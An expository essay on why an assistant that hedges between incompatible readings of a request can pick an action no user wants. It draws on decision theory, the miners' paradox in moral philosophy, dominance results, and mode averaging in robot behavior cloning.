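# Why hedging across incompatible user goals can yield actions no user wants

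## Averaging actions and weighing outcomes

Hedging across goals means choosing one action to cover several things a person might want. An AI assistant may do this when a request has more than one reading and the conversation doesn't make clear which one the user means. The compromise is often sensible, but sometimes it fails under every reading, and picking one at random would have worked better.

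A manager gives an assistant a twenty-page audit report and writes, "Shorten this for Thursday's meeting." She may want either a single page that people can read at the table or the full report without its repetitions, so that the accountants can still find every figure. The assistant returns ten pages, which is too long to read at the table and leaves out half the figures.

A user's *goal* is what she wants from a request, and two goals are *incompatible* when no single action satisfies both. Many ambiguous requests involve compatible goals. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published guidelines for how its models should behave, discusses a user who asks for the roster of the Giants, a name shared by two baseball teams and an American football team. One long reply can list all three rosters, and the user can skip what she doesn't need. The goals in the audit report example are incompatible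 because no version of the report can be both one page long and complete.

An assistant usually has some idea of which goal is more likely. Its *belief over goals* gives each goal g the user may have a probability p(g), and these probabilities add up to one. A *utility* U(a, g) is a number for how well action a serves a user whose goal is g. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe the situation as a cooperative game in which user and assistant share one reward, but only the user knows the goal that determines it. The assistant revises its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance that a user with that goal would have written the message, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the manager mentions that the accountants are coming, the full report becomes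 more probable, because someone who wanted a one-page handout would have had less reason to mention it.

### Commit, hedge, ask or defer

An assistant that is still unsure what the user means can respond in four ways. It can *commit*, which means acting fully on one reading. For example, OpenAI recommends that an assistant asked about popular colleges in Rochester list the ones in Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant a different Rochester. Without that remark, the reply would be a *silent commitment*, because it wouldn't tell the user that the assistant had chosen one reading over another.

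*Hedging* means choosing one action or answer that covers several possible goals, as the ten-page report tries to do and the triple roster does. *Asking* means putting a question to the user before taking a step that depends on the answer. *Deferring* means leaving the decision, or the step that depends on it, to the user or another responsible person. Asking differs from deferring because the assistant still makes the choice, with better information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a standard criterion for deferring to an expert, under which the system should hand over the decision when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query.

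Researchers who label chatbot replies make similar distinctions. *It Depends* (2025) separates replies that commit to an interpretation from clarifying questions, hedges and refusals, and identifies hedges by conditional wording such as "if you meant X".

"Hedging" more commonly means voicing doubt. *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts a reply as hedged if it contains opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats that qualify its position. "The invoice probably dates from March" is a hedge of this kind. The user has a single goal, which is to learn the date, and the assistant is unsure of it. The ten-page report fits neither of two goals, even though every sentence in it may be confident and correct. The assistant can settle the date by looking up the invoice, but it can't learn what the manager wants to hand out on Thursday by checking the audit figures.

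OpenAI's guidelines have separate entries for incomplete knowledge of the user's intent and for questions that go beyond what the assistant knows ("Express uncertainty"). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, rejects "hedge-everything" help. Anthropic wants the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

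### Two procedures with one name

Even when "hedging" refers strictly to goals, it can name two different calculations. Write a\*(g) for the best action for goal g, the one a well-informed assistant would take if it knew that g was the goal. *Averaging actions* means working out a\*(g) for every goal and executing the blend

Σ p(g) · a\*(g),

where Σ stands for the sum over all the goals. *Weighing outcomes* means scoring each available action under every goal and choosing the action a with the largest value of

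Σ p(g) · U(a, g).

The formulas look alike, but they multiply the probabilities by different things. Averaging actions multiplies them by the best action for each goal. It uses the utility only to find those actions, so it never evaluates the blend. Weighing outcomes multiplies the probabilities by each action's scores and then chooses an action based on the results. It can still choose a compromise if the compromise scores well.

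Weighing outcomes is the textbook rule of decision theory. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, states it with losses in place of utilities. The action with the smallest expected loss, given the decision maker's probabilities, is traditionally called the *Bayes act*. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the same rule to assistants that work in language. A language model scores a candidate action against each goal the user might have, and the action's value is the weighted average of those scores. They also point out that the reward can take intermediate values, so maximizing it is a different problem from identifying the user's goal. An action that is not the best for any single goal may still have the highest average score.

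The main reason to average actions is that it takes little work. A designer who already has a good controller for each goal needs only the goals' probabilities and some arithmetic. Weighing outcomes requires a list of candidate actions and a score for each candidate under each goal, and the scores may be wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that an assistant cannot access the true reward and must estimate it, and that it can track only a small set of possible goals.

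Literal averaging also requires actions that can be added and scaled, such as temperatures and steering angles. Two summaries of an audit report can't be added, but a written summary can still be a compromise between two goals. Scoring it under each goal shows whether it is any good.

### A room at 18 or 24 degrees

Suppose an assistant controls the heating for a user who wants the room at either 18 or 24 degrees Celsius, with equal probability. Averaging the two settings gives 21 degrees. Whether that is a good setting depends on how much the user minds a temperature other than the one they want.

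Suppose her discomfort is the square of the error. At 21 the room is three degrees off under either goal, so her discomfort is 9 for certain. At 18 it is 0 if she wanted 18 and 36 if she wanted 24, for an average of 18, and the average at 24 is the same. For any setting c, the expected discomfort is (c − 21)² + 9, which is lowest at 21, so weighing outcomes leads to the same setting as averaging actions.

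Now suppose she is satisfied only if the room is within one degree of the temperature she wants, and all larger misses are equally bad. A setting of 21 fails under both goals, while any setting from 17 to 19 or from 23 to 25 has a 50% chance of satisfying her. Weighing outcomes therefore picks a setting from one of these two ranges. Averaging actions still produces 21, because the probabilities and the two ideal temperatures have not changed. The setting of 21 is a *dominated action*, because a coin toss between 18 and 24 would give her an even chance of being satisfied under either goal, and 21 gives her no chance under either.

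The problem is that the goals are too far apart for the user's tolerance. If she could tolerate three degrees either way, 21 would satisfy her whichever temperature she wanted, and the goals would no longer be incompatible.

The example also shows how much is lost when the assistant doesn't know the user's goal. *Act or Clarify* (2026) uses the term *expected regret* for the loss from taking the best available action now compared with what full information would allow, and proposes that people ask clarifying questions when it is large. For the user with the one-degree tolerance, the best setting chosen without knowing the goal succeeds half the time and an informed choice always would, so the expected regret is half a success. Under squared error, the expected regret is 9, so knowing the goal would still improve the outcome even though the middle setting is the right choice without that knowledge.

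### What the best guess depends on

Statisticians face the same problem whenever they must report a single number for an uncertain quantity. The best number depends on how it will be scored. Under squared error, it is the mean of the probability distribution, as Gneiting explains. Under absolute error (the size of the miss), it is any median, a value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. If only an exact hit counts, it is the mode, or most probable value.

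These answers differ when the user has a third possible goal. If there is a 40% chance that the user wants 18 degrees, a 25% chance that they want 20 and a 35% chance that they want 24, the mean is 20.6 degrees.

| Setting | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance of an exact match | Chance of being within one degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 40% | 40% |
| 19 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0% | 65% |
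| 20 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 25% | 25% |
| 20.6 | 6.84 | 2.38 | 0% | 25% |
| 24 | 18.4 | 3.4 | 35% | 35% |

The best action is 20.6 degrees when scored by squared error, 20 by absolute error, 18 by an exact match and 19 by a match within one degree. Averaging actions gives 20.6 in all four cases.

Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, describe the general rule for scoring with a tolerance. Among intervals that extend by the tolerance to either side of their midpoint, the one containing the most probability is chosen, and its midpoint is the guess. In the last column, that interval runs from 18 to 20. The user would not prefer its midpoint, 19, under any of her three possible goals, but it satisfies her under two of them. Weighing outcomes leads to this successful hedge, while committing to the most likely goal and averaging actions both miss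 it.

People rarely say how they want errors scored. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who complained that surveys ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without defining "best", so some may report means and others medians or modes. A user who asks for a comfortable room likewise leaves "comfortable" undefined. Squared error is a common choice in such cases, and it was the most popular measure of forecasting error in the leading 2008 journals that Gneiting surveyed. But its popularity isn't evidence that a particular user's discomfort grows with the square of the error.

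### When a middle action beats a gamble

A user's utility U(a, g) is *concave* in the action a if a straight line drawn between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. In that case, Jensen's inequality implies that a weighted average of several actions serves a user with goal g at least as well as a lottery that picks each action with probability equal to its weight.

In the first version of the heating example, utility is minus the squared error, which is concave. A user who wants 18 degrees gets a utility of −9 from a setting of 21. A coin toss between 18 and 24 would give her 0 or −36, an average of −18, so she prefers 21. With the one-degree tolerance, her utility is 1 within one degree of 18 and 0 everywhere else, which is no longer concave. She now prefers the coin toss, because it gives her an average utility of one half, while a setting of 21 gives her 0.

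This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because averaging can match or beat a lottery over actions and still do worse than committing to one of them. Suppose the user wants 18 degrees with probability 70% and 24 with probability 30%, and we score by absolute error, which also gives a concave utility. The averaged setting is 19.8, which misses by 2.52 degrees on average. A lottery that picks 18 with probability 70% and 24 with probability 30% misses by the same amount, consistent with Jensen's inequality, which implies that averaging is no worse than the lottery. But committing to 18 misses by only 1.8 degrees on average, so averaging is still the wrong choice.

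For averaging to be right whatever the belief, the user's preferences must have a quite particular shape. Gneiting recounts a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1971. Under mild conditions, the mean is the best guess for every probability distribution only if the loss has the form

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where x is the guess, y the true value, φ a convex function (one that curves upward) and φ′ its slope. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Savage also showed that, apart from rescaling, squared error is the only loss of this form that depends solely on the difference between guess and truth. So if a miss of three degrees bothers the user equally anywhere on the scale, averaging is safe under every belief only if a miss of six degrees bothers her exactly four times as much.

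Many tasks don't have this shape. Once a handout is too long to read at the table, a few more pages hardly matter, and a train ticket to a town halfway between two possible destinations is worth no more than a ticket to somewhere else. In such tasks, good actions form separate clusters, and the actions between them fail. Roboticists call each cluster a *mode*, using the statistical term loosely. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a robot trained with squared error on demonstrations from several modes learns their mean, which typically lies in none of them.

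## The miners' problem: a compromise that is right

Moral philosophers have a well-known counterexample to one simple rule against bad compromises, which is never to take an action that no fully informed person would choose. In the version that Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss in *Ifs and Oughts*, ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft they are in and have only enough sandbags to block one. If they block one shaft, all the water runs into the other and drowns anyone inside. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner dies.

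Suppose the two shafts are equally likely.

| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Rescuers who don't know where the miners are should leave both shafts open, accepting one certain death to avoid an even chance that all ten die. They would never do this if they knew where the miners were, because one miner would die unnecessarily.

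The best choice depends on how unsure the rescuers are. If the miners are in A with probability p, blocking A saves 10p of them on average and blocking B saves 10(1 − p). Blocking neither saves nine for certain, so it is best when p is between 10% and 90%. At 95%, the rescuers should block A, which saves 9.5 on average.

### Floodgates and drugs

Donald Regan described a case with this structure in a note to *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). Parfit's unpublished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) cites that note and tells the story with miners and three floodgates. Closing Gate 1 or Gate 2 saves either ten men or none, depending on where they are, and closing Gate 3 saves nine either way. Parfit calls an act *objectively right* if it is what the agent ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts, and *subjectively right* if it is what the agent ought to do given what there is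 reason to believe. Closing Gate 3 is subjectively right, although it is certain to be objectively wrong.

Parfit uses the case to argue against the tempting rule of doing whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Gates 1 and 2 each have a 50% chance of being the objectively right choice and Gate 3 has none, so rescuers who followed the rule would gamble with ten lives. An assistant that always commits to the most probable reading of a request follows the same rule.

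In Frank Jackson's 1991 version (quoted in full in Mason 2013, *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*), a doctor named Jill is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Jackson concludes that she should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

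The rescuers and Jill are unsure about facts, and everyone involved in each case wants the same thing. An assistant unsure of a user's goal faces the same calculation, with possible goals in place of possible shafts. But the rescuers can count lives saved whichever shaft the miners are in, while an assistant may have no common unit for measuring success at two different goals.

### Whether "ought" depends on the facts

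Kolodny and MacFarlane derive a paradox from the case. Rescuers thinking it over would naturally accept four statements:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. If shaft A is where the miners are, it is the one we ought to block.
3. If shaft B is where the miners are, it is the one we ought to block.
4. The miners are either in shaft A or in shaft B.

Statements 2, 3 and 4 seem to imply that either we ought to block A or we ought to block B. That contradicts statement 1.

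Objectivists hold that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, known and unknown, so they deny that the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open. But the rescuers can't act on facts they don't have. G. E. Moore replied that people can be justified in saying they ought to do something if it is probably the best act. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this doesn't help here, because the rescuers know for certain that leaving both shafts open is not the best act in light of the facts. They add the example of a driver at a blind intersection on a country road. Speeding through would very probably turn out fine, but it would still be wrong. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision, the answer could change even though the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes stayed the same.

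Some objectivists accept the uncomfortable conclusion. Mason reports that Fred Feldman considered a case like Jackson's and insisted that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact be best. Mason thinks the example alone can't settle the matter. Another common argument is that only a standard based on the agent's information can guide action, but Mason finds this weak too, because someone who reasons badly may be unable to work out what a reasonable person would do with the same information. Mason still defends an information-based standard, using the beliefs, probabilities and values that would be reasonable in the agent's position.

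Subjectivists, in Kolodny and MacFarlane's terms, make "ought" depend on what the agent knows. They keep statement 1 but weaken statements 2 and 3 to say that the rescuers ought to block a shaft if they *know* the miners are in it. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this makes poor sense of advice. Someone who knows the miners are in A might tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" concerned only what the rescuers knew when they made their plan, this good advice would be false.

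*The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) defends the subjectivist verdict by asking how the rescuers would judge themselves afterwards. If they had blocked A on a guess and been right, all ten miners would have survived, but the rescuers would still have taken an irresponsible risk. Andrić contrasts them with Oedipus, who concludes that he acted wrongly once he learns whom he has killed and married. On Andrić's reading, statement 2 is true only in the sense that if the miners are in A, blocking A would be the best thing to happen.

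Another reply is that "ought" has two senses, along the lines of Parfit's distinction, so that statement 1 is true in one sense and its apparent contradiction in the other. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that the adviser and the rescuers would then be using "ought" in different senses and not disagreeing, when they plainly do disagree. They also describe an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will behave, and so can see that blocking A will save nine for certain, while leaving both shafts open will save either all or none. "You ought to block A" is good advice here, but it follows neither from all the facts nor from what the rescuers know.

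Kolodny and MacFarlane keep all four statements and reject the inference. They deny that modus ponens, the rule that lets one conclude Q from "if P, then Q" and P, is always valid, because new information can change which options rank highest. Blocking A is best supposing the miners are there, but it doesn't follow that people who don't know this ought to block A. Wolfgang Schwarz also ties "ought" to a body of information, and ranks possible outcomes by the expected value of the act that leads to them. Relative to the facts, the rescuers ought to block the shaft with the miners in it, but relative to their own information, they ought to block neither.

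*Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) takes up a related puzzle. If the rescuers objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B, it seems to follow that they objectively ought to block a shaft. Yet they could apparently know this and still be right to block neither. The essay rejects the inference because "block a shaft" also covers blocking the wrong one, which would be worse than blocking neither. An assistant would make the same mistake if it reasoned that because the manager wants either a one-page handout or a full report, it must deliver one of the two.

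Most of this dispute is about the word "ought" rather than what the rescuers should do. Kolodny and MacFarlane treat it as obvious that the rescuers should block neither shaft, and expect most moral theories to agree. The dispute matters more to anyone who grades an assistant. A grader applies the objectivist standard if they know the user's goal and mark every answer that is less than ideal for it as wrong. Such a grader would fail the rescuers for blocking neither shaft and saving nine miners, whichever shaft the miners were in.

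### Comparing a compromise with a coin toss

A better test has to allow leaving both shafts open but still rule out compromises that help nobody. For example, a driverless car might be approaching a barrier with a clear path on either side. The passenger wants to pass on one particular side, but the car doesn't know which. The side the passenger wants scores 1, and the other side and a collision with the barrier both score 0, even though a collision would be worse.

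| Action | Score in the first case | Score in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Block neither shaft | 9 | 9 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |
| Steer into the barrier | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between left and right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Leaving both shafts open is better than a coin toss wherever the miners are, whereas steering into the barrier is worse than a coin toss whichever side the passenger prefers. Steering into the barrier is therefore a dominated action, like the 21-degree setting for the user who tolerated an error of only one degree.

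The coin toss is only a comparison, but without it the test would miss bad compromises. Going left doesn't beat hitting the barrier under both goals, because the two tie at 0 if the passenger wants to go right. *Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) gives an example in which the compromise looks more attractive. One action scores 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, another scores 1 and 4, and a compromise scores 2 in both. Neither of the first two actions beats the compromise in both cases, but a coin toss between them does, because it averages 2.5 in each.

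Suppose leaving both shafts open saved m miners instead of nine. If m is less than 5, a coin toss is better wherever the miners are. If m is 6, leaving the shafts open passes the test, but it is the best choice only when the probability that the miners are in A is between 40% and 60%.

### Pearce's result

These examples follow a general rule. If there are finitely many actions and goals, an action has the best expected score under some belief about which goal the user has exactly when no mixture of other actions beats it under every goal. A mixture chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, for example by a coin toss. David Pearce proved this for games in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), where each player is uncertain about the other players' moves. Here the user's possible goals take the place of those moves.

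Half of the proof is short. Suppose some lottery scores higher than action x under every goal. Its expected score is then higher than x's for any belief about the user's goal. A lottery's expected score is the average of the expected scores of its actions, weighted by their probabilities, so at least one of those actions has a higher expected score than x. A system that weighs outcomes correctly would choose that action or a better one, so it never picks a dominated action like x, even if its belief about the user is badly wrong.

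The other half requires showing that every undominated action is best for some belief. Battigalli's proof compares the action x with a lottery α under a belief μ, using

D(α, μ) = expected score of α − expected score of x.

Imagine a critic who chooses the lottery to make D large and a defender who chooses the belief to make it small. If x is undominated, then whatever lottery the critic names, the defender can answer with a goal under which the lottery does no better than x. John von Neumann's maxmin theorem states that

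max over α of min over μ of D(α, μ) = min over μ of max over α of D(α, μ),

so the defender does just as well by going first. There must be a single belief under which no lottery beats x, and x is a best action for that belief.

Battigalli calls this the Wald–Pearce lemma. Abraham Wald had found a related result in statistics in the 1940s, before Pearce. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, studied a statistician who must make a decision without knowing the true probability distribution, and whose loss depends on both the decision and the distribution. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, dealt with finitely many distributions and decisions.

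Battigalli's example includes an action that scores 4 and 0, next to the one that scores 4 and 1. The first action is never better and sometimes worse, which makes it *weakly* dominated, but no mixture beats it in both cases. A system that is certain of the first case could choose it, because the two actions then have the same expected score. Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove in *Dominance and Optimality* that, with finitely many goals, an action is best for some belief that gives every goal a positive probability exactly when it is not even weakly dominated. An assistant that keeps at least a small probability on each goal will therefore avoid needless harm under the unlikely ones.

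A system that picks a dominated action has not weighed outcomes correctly by the scores used in the test, but one that picks an undominated action may still have chosen badly. For example, leaving both shafts open is undominated, but it is the wrong choice when the rescuers are 95% sure that the miners are in A. An undominated action may also be best only under a belief that nobody could reasonably hold, and both Parfit and Mason judge an act by what the agent had reason to believe.

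### Scores, scales and missing options

The test needs more than a ranking of outcomes. In Jackson's case, if John's death scores 0, a complete cure 1 and partial relief r, then choosing between drugs B and C at random scores one half on average, whichever is the cure. Drug A is therefore dominated if r is below one half. John has a minor complaint, which puts r close to 1. If he had a fatal disease and drug A gave him only one more day, r would be close to 0 and Jill should gamble on a cure. The ranking of cure, relief and death is the same in both versions. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Allan Gibbard's point that facts-based "oughts" yield only a ranking of the sure alternatives, while a choice under uncertainty also depends on how far apart they are in value.

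Weighing outcomes also requires a common scale across goals. Suppose the manager with the audit report could get a single page, the full report or a four-page version with the main figures. On a scale from 0 to 10, the single page scores 10 if she wants a handout and 0 if she wants the full record. The full report scores 0 and 10, and the four-page version scores 6 either way. If both goals are equally likely, the expected scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the four-page version is best. But a missing figure might matter three times as much to her as an unwieldy handout. Tripling every score for the full-record goal changes the expected scores to 5, 15 and 12, which makes the full report best.

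The dominance test gives the same result on both scales. On the original scale, a coin toss between the single page and the full report scores 5 and 5, against 6 and 6 for the four-page version. Tripling the second goal's scores makes these 5 and 15, against 6 and 18. Multiplying all the scores for one goal by a positive number can't change which action does better under that goal, so someone checking an assistant for dominated actions can score each goal separately. But tripling a goal's scores can change which action has the highest expected score, just as raising that goal's probability from 50% to 75% would. The assistant therefore needs a way to compare the goals before it can choose among the undominated actions. With a single user, it can at least ask which failure she would mind more, and by how much.

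Whether an action is dominated also depends on which other actions are available. Parfit stipulates that the rescuers must choose before they can find out where the men are. Suppose instead that they could telephone someone who knows, but c miners would die on average because of the delay. Calling and then blocking the right shaft would save an average of 10 − c miners, whichever shaft they are in. If c is less than 1, this is better than saving nine by leaving both shafts open, so the compromise is now dominated, although it was right when the rescuers couldn't call. The manager's assistant can usually ask her whether she wants a handout or the full record, so it is usually in the position of rescuers who can call.

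## A robot trained on two ways of doing one task

A system that weighs outcomes correctly never picks a dominated action, but many robots copy people instead of weighing outcomes. In *behavior cloning*, a person demonstrates a task many times, for instance by steering a robot arm remotely, and a neural network learns to map each observation to the action the person took. Roboticists call this mapping a *policy*. Training uses only the recorded pairs of observations and actions, with no reward signal and no practice on the task. Many policies predict a short sequence of future movements, called an *action chunk*, instead of one movement at a time.

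Demonstrators may act differently in the same situation. Datres and colleagues give three reasons: people have different styles, several choices may be equally good, and the choice may depend on something missing from the robot's observations. The network is then trained on conflicting actions for the same input, and what it learns depends on how training scores its errors.

### Why squared error steers into the obstacle

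Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle. Half the demonstrators steered at −1 (left) and half at +1 (right). A policy that outputs the steering value c has an average squared error of

½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = c² + 1,

which is lowest at c = 0, straight ahead. Hitting the obstacle costs 1 and steering fully to either side costs 2, so training penalizes a policy that gets past the obstacle twice as heavily as one that hits it.

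The same thing happens with any set of demonstrations. Let m be the mean of the actions a that people took after a given observation, and write a − c as (a − m) + (m − c). Squaring this and averaging over the demonstrations gives

average of (a − c)² = variance of a + (m − c)².

The cross term drops out because a − m averages to zero. The variance doesn't depend on the policy, so the best output is c = m. More demonstrations or a larger network would only bring the policy closer to m. Even if 70% of the demonstrators went right, the mean would be 0.4, and the robot might still clip the obstacle. Minimizing squared error therefore averages the demonstrated actions, with the demonstrators' frequencies as weights in place of the probabilities of goals, and the formula has no term for collisions.

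Using absolute error, which is lowest at a median, only partly solves the problem. If the examples split evenly between left and right, every steering value from −1 to +1 is a median, so the middle gives the same average error as either side. If 70% go right, the best output is +1.

Bishop (1994) pointed out in *Mixture Density Networks* that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. A standard example is a robot arm with two segments of equal length that has to reach a point one segment length to the right of its shoulder and one segment length up. It can do so with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow bent by 90°, or with the shoulder at 90° and the elbow bent by −90°. Averaging the joint angles gives a shoulder at 45° and a straight elbow, which overshoots the point by 0.59 segment lengths.

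### Mode averaging and mode collapse

*Mode averaging* means producing an action between the modes that belongs to none of them, as when the car drives straight ahead. *Mode collapse* means producing only one of the modes, as when the car always goes left. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, has two versions that help explain why a policy does one or the other.

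Let p(a) be the probability that a demonstrator takes action a after some observation, and q(a) the probability that the learned policy does. The *forward* divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)],

and the *reverse* divergence swaps the two distributions:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) · log [q(a) / p(a)].

Behavior cloning usually maximizes the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated actions. With unlimited data, this is the same as minimizing the forward divergence. *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* (2023) notes that the objective reduces to squared error when the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, so the policy again learns the mean of the demonstrated actions.

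Suppose the demonstrators go left 49% of the time, right 49% of the time and straight ahead 2% of the time. The learner can't match these figures and must choose between two policies.

| Policy | Left | Straight | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Left-leaning | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.64 |

The forward divergence is lower for the centered policy, which drives straight at the obstacle half the time. It averages over what the demonstrators did, so it heavily penalizes the left-leaning policy for giving 1% probability to a turn they took 49% of the time. The reverse divergence is lower for the left-leaning policy, because it averages over what the policy does and so penalizes the centered policy for often going straight when the demonstrators hardly ever did.

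In experiments reported in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), a learner limited to a bell curve of fixed width drove into the obstacle when trained with the forward divergence, but settled on one of the demonstrated modes when trained with the reverse divergence. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) says that mode averaging can be dangerous and that researchers often prefer the reverse divergence for this reason.

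The reverse divergence is harder to use, however, because it requires the demonstrators' probability for whatever action the learner proposes, and a set of recordings doesn't provide that. Adversarial methods train a second network to tell demonstrated behavior from generated behavior, and use it to estimate the ratio between the demonstrators' and the learner's probabilities. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) classifies these methods as more mode-seeking than behavior cloning. Like language models, they also tend to lose variety.

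If the policy could match the demonstrators exactly, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them wouldn't matter. Most remedies therefore keep the forward divergence, or something close to it, and let the policy represent several modes.

### Policies that can represent several modes

Bishop proposed the *mixture density network*, which outputs several bell curves and a weight for each. In the obstacle example, it could learn one curve around −1 and another around +1, each with a weight of one half. The robot picks a curve at random according to the weights and draws an action from it. It must not use the mean of the whole mixture, which is still 0. Bishop tested the method on finding joint angles that put a robot's hand in a given place.

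Another approach is to divide the range of actions into bins and treat the choice as classification. With bins for left, straight and right, the network can assign them probabilities of 50%, 0% and 50%. But Machado and Antonelo (2026) point out in *Diffusion-2BC* that bins are coarse and can separate movements that belong together. If some drivers pass slowly on the left and others pass fast on the right, separate predictions for steering and speed may combine into a fast pass on the left.

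*Energy-based* policies score each pair of observation and action, and the robot searches for an action with a good score. Passing the obstacle on either side can score well while heading for the middle scores badly. The score measures how closely an action resembles the demonstrations, which may be unrelated to its value to a user. The search takes time whenever the robot acts.

*Latent-variable* policies add a hidden code to the input. During training, an encoder network computes the code from the observation and the demonstrated action, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the observation and the code. The code can record "left" or "right", so the decoder no longer has to fit conflicting actions to the same input. When the robot acts on its own, there is no demonstrated action to encode, so it draws a code at random from a fixed or learned distribution called the *prior*.

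Training must keep the encoder's codes close to the prior, or the decoder won't learn to use the random codes. The usual method adds a penalty, with weight β, for the KL divergence between the two. Datres and colleagues prove that under this penalty the code can carry at most C/β units of information, where C doesn't depend on β. Identifying one of K equally likely modes takes log K units (0.69 for two modes and 2.77 for sixteen). If β is too large, the code can't carry enough information to identify the mode, and the decoder goes back to averaging.

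In a task with four modes, the policy succeeded 94% of the time at β = 0.01, 73% at 0.02 and never at 0.04. The theoretical limit on β for identifying the mode 90% of the time was 0.365, so a policy can still fail with β well below the limit. ACT, a widely used latent-variable method, has a default β of 10, which Datres and colleagues expect to produce policies with a single mode. Some policies replace the continuous code with an entry from a learned list, called a *codebook*, but Datres and colleagues' version trained unreliably and sometimes collapsed completely.

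*Diffusion* policies start from random noise and turn it into an action in many small steps. For training, the designer adds noise to a demonstrated action a₀:

aₜ = √ᾱₜ · a₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls toward zero as the step number t rises. The network receives the noisy action, the step number and the observation, and learns to predict ε. To act, the robot draws pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

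The network learns these predictions with squared error, so it still learns a mean, but now only of the demonstrated actions that could have produced the noisy one. For a noisy steering value of 0.5, that mean is 0.61 when ᾱₜ is 0.5. When ᾱₜ is 0.9, it is above 0.999, because an action that started at −1 would almost never end up at 0.5 with so little noise. Different starting noise leads the robot to different sides of the obstacle.

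*Flow* policies mix noise u and a demonstrated action a into (1 − t)u + ta, where t runs from 0 to 1, and learn the velocity a − u that leads from the noise to the action. They also need several steps, because a single full step from u lands on the mean action m. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and carries no information about a, so the best prediction of the velocity is m − u.

In *IMLE Policy*, Rana, Lee and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Demonstrators starting from the center went left and right equally often, but a single-step flow policy produced an averaged path. A diffusion policy did better, although near the edges it favored the more common side. Rana and colleagues propose generating several actions for each demonstration, discarding any that are already very close to it, and moving the nearest remaining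 one toward it. Every demonstration, including those showing rarer ways of doing the task, then has a generated action nearby.

A robot that can choose either mode may start left and then switch to the right if it chooses again at every step. To avoid this, Rana and colleagues' robot generates a batch of plans and keeps the one closest to the unexecuted part of its previous plan. It occasionally picks a plan at random so that it doesn't stay with a bad one forever.

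Machado and Antonelo tested diffusion in a task where an image contains one or more toy shapes and any point on any shape is a correct answer. Regression, which predicts a single action directly, missed the nearest shape by 4.02 units on average, while diffusion missed by 0.68. But diffusion was slower in their driving experiments, where 100 decisions took about five seconds with regression and 32 with diffusion.

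### The gap between the modes

Even a policy built for several modes can produce actions that fall between them. Diffusion and flow policies of the kind Datres and colleagues analyze use a continuous mapping to turn each noise value into one action. If some noise values produce paths to the left of the obstacle and others produce paths to the right, values between them must produce paths in between. The mapping can make this range of noise values small only by changing very quickly within it.

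Datres and colleagues put this as an inequality:

L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)).

L is the greatest rate at which the action changes with the noise, and B is the probability of an action that belongs to no mode. N is the number of modes with probability above τ, and Δ is the smallest distance between modes. The last factor is the height of the standard bell curve at the point with probability τ to its left.

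For steering values of −1 and +1, Δ is 2. If the policy goes to each side more than 40% of the time, the right-hand side is about 0.39. A mapping with L = 10 must then produce a steering value between the two modes at least 3.9% of the time, and one with L = 100 at least 0.39%. Designers often smooth their networks to stabilize training, which keeps L low and can push a policy toward fewer modes.

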